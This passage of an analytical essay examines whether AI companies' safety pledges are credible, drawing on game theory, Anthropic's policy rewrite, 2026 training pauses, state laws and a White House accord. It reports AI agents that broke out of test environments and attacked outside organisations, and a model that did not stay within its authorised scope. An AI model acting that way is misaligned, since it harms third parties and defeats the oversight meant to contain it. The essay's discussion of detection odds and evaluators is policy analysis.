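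Conditional pledges can work, since the two alternating parties in the earlier example kept theirs for as long as each could see the other doing the same. But an AI company has to judge what happens inside its rival's laboratories, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that the rival has become careless. A single large developer that pledges nothing could also release every other company from its conditional pledge.

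Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new text as a commitment to safety that applies only while Anthropic is in the lead, and objects that it requires nothing to happen before a release. On this reading, Anthropic will try to match rivals' strong safety measures but will not let a failure to do so delay it. The LessWrong copy includes the defence that people should judge a revision on its merits and not assume that loosening an earlier commitment is bad in itself. That is fair for a single revision, but a pledge to pause was useful mainly because it would apply when the company no longer wanted it to. A company that may revise its pledge on the merits has the same problem as Kydland and Prescott's policymaker, who can abandon a promised policy once it no longer seems best.

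### What the rewrite cost

Investors do not seem to have penalized Anthropic for the change. The company raised money at a valuation of $380 billion twelve days before the new policy took effect. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that its next private valuation, in May, was $965 billion, and that the offer price in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

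Customers did not leave either. The figures in the prospectus imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the quarter that included the rewrite, $11.5 billion in the next and $17 billion in the one after that. Growth slowed in the last of these quarters, which Mowshowitz attributes to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's. Hardly any business would have chosen a coding assistant because of a clause about pausing.

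The staff did not walk out. NDTV reported in September that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everybody. That was almost seven months after the rewrite, and one resignation does little harm to a company of this size, even if it was expensive for him.

The criticism was sharp but came mostly from people who follow AI policy closely. The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* made the complaint in its title. These critics resemble the well-informed audiences in Lohmann's account, who were too few to decide an election. The fight with the Pentagon broke out in the same week as the rewrite and probably took most of the general public's spare attention, so it is unclear how people would have reacted in a quieter month.

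Anthropic might have grown even faster had it kept its old pledge, and nobody can observe that alternative. But it suffered nothing like the fall of the lira after President Erdoğan dismissed his third central bank governor.

Part of the explanation is that people who stop believing an AI company's safety pledge usually have no contract with the company to renegotiate. In the monetary example, unions that stop believing the government protect themselves by demanding higher wages, which hurts the government. Employees, large customers and insurers do have contracts with AI companies, but the people most exposed to a dangerous model mostly don't.

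Distrust may instead make the next promise less valuable. On the day Anthropic's shares listed, Dario Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", according to Hindustan Times. Read literally, this goes further than the February policy, in which Anthropic declined to bind itself unless its rivals did the same. Investors do not seem to have feared that safety would cost them much, since the shares opened about 34 per cent above the offer price that day, though they later lost some of that gain, according to The Tech Portal.

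### The example again, with breaches that may go unnoticed

The earlier repeated game assumed that everybody sees a breach. Suppose, as an illustration, that an AI company is in the government's position in that game. It gains 1.33 once by breaking a trusted promise, then loses 2 in every later year because outsiders distrust it. If each year counts half as much as the one before, those later losses add up to 2. If outsiders notice the breach only with probability q, the expected penalty is 2q, and the company keeps its promise only if q is at least 0.67. If outsiders forgive after a year, the penalty is at most 1, and the company breaks its promise even if everybody is watching.

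Patience and temptation both change the answer a great deal, as the next table shows for permanent distrust.

| Weight on next year | Total cost of distrust | Lowest q if the breach gains 1.33 | Lowest q if it gains 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | No q is enough |
| 0.75 | 6 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

A patient company that stood to gain only modestly from breaking a pledge would keep it even if outsiders caught only one breach in twenty. This is the best argument for expecting reputation to work, and it applies to founders who expect to run their company for decades. It applies much less to people who believe the next two or three years will settle which company leads, because they have reason to put little weight on what comes after. A rival's new model can also suddenly raise the gain from a breach, just as an approaching election raised it for the government.

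The table leaves out the possibility that a breach causes a catastrophe before any penalty arrives. Inflation builds up over months, and a central bank that has let it rise can bring it down again, though painfully. A dangerous model may do its harm in the first year, before distrust begins in the second. Suppose that breaking the pledge carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that does 1,000 of damage to society, in the same units. Society's expected loss is 10, many times the company's gain of 1.33. But if the company would bear only a twentieth of the damage, because it can't lose more than it owns, its own expected loss is 0.5. With next year again counting half as much as this year and q at 0.3, reputation adds 0.6. The total deterrent of 1.1 is less than the gain, so the company breaks the pledge.

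The company might also misjudge the 1 per cent, as Erdoğan seems to have misjudged what cheap credit would do to prices.

### Companies did stop in 2026

Several companies nonetheless held back in the summer and autumn of 2026, when the model above might lead one to expect the opposite. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and described the pause in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic had found that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and it described its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

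| Company and date | What it stopped | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models due for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Some weeks of progress |
| Anthropic, by the end of August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Little that shows in its accounts: third-quarter revenue still rose 47 per cent |
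| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An open-ended delay, until it trusted new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests | Sales of a new flagship, for an unknown period |

The Associated Press reported the broader September pause, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

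The shelved release is the strongest of these cases because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks. The training pauses were smaller sacrifices and partly served the companies' own interests, since a firm whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits and investigations. Both companies were also responding to incidents with outside victims. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. In the example's terms, q was close to 1. A testing shortcut that harmed nobody would have been much less likely to produce a pause.

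OpenAI and Anthropic began the pauses themselves and could choose when to end them. No public agency clearly had the power to order either company to stop training. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a safety committee that can halt a release, under terms the company agreed with the two attorneys general in 2025, though the committee would rely mostly on information from the company. Anthropic's board could have ordered a pause, but only with the support of at least some of the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

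Employees also pressed for restraint in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Staff are probably the audience these companies fear most, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023. Signing a letter requires fairly little sacrifice, and this one would have more force if its signatories were prepared to quit, or to refuse particular work, when a company ignored it.

On 12 September Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety. He proposed that companies coordinate and governments cooperate on the pace of development, and that outside evaluators work inside the companies. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment.

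Embedded evaluators address the weakest point in the arrangement by making it more likely that someone not on the company's payroll notices a breach. How much more likely depends on terms that a press statement doesn't settle. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish, or whom the company can remove, is in a weaker position than a national statistics office. Evaluators also don't increase the penalty for a breach once the public knows about it.

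Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus the same way as its February policy, as a promise to host the evaluators but to slow development only if the rest of the industry does. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic likewise said in a June report that it would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did too. It has attached a condition only to the promise that would be harder to keep, which is what one would expect of a company that took its own warnings about competition seriously.

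### Laws that attach duties to a published policy

Legislators can make a company's own promise partly enforceable without deciding what it should promise. California did this with SB 53, in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish and explain any material change within thirty days. They may not make materially false statements about how they are carrying out the framework, and they must report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 also attaches duties to a developer's published policy.

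The fines are tiny relative to revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The laws matter more because they force disclosure. A company that quietly ignores its framework now breaks the law, while one that rewrites it must announce and explain the change, which pushes companies to announce breaches instead of hiding them. In the example, this raises q but barely changes the temptation or the loss from distrust. Anthropic had already published and explained its February rewrite, and as far as anyone can tell, it did the company very little harm.

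Companies can also adapt what they publish, since a framework that specifies less is harder to violate. Anthropic says it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its voluntary policy. This sensibly keeps lawyers' definitions out of a safety plan, but the legal duty may then cover the compliance document and not the more ambitious pledge.

The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, its commissioners answer to the President, so a company's legal risk from breaking a safety promise depends partly on the White House's opinion of it. Private plaintiffs are less predictable. Moran mentions a suit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Once a company goes public, its shareholders can sue over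 misleading statements, though Anthropic has reduced that risk by telling them how badly things could go. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School says the company is asking investors to fund the race "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety".

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding. On paper it improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring, and an auditor who published a verdict each year would supply some of what Wang's team found missing.

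The political cost of breaking the Accord would depend on Trump, whose name is on it. In the same week, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, so a company that cut a safety test to stay ahead of a Chinese rival might expect his approval. A company that slowed down might have more to fear from him. Congress is more likely to cause trouble for a company that broke the Accord from January 2027, when the Democrats who won it can call executives to testify and demand documents. But they would first need to learn that the company had broken its word, and an auditor hired by that company may be reluctant to tell them.
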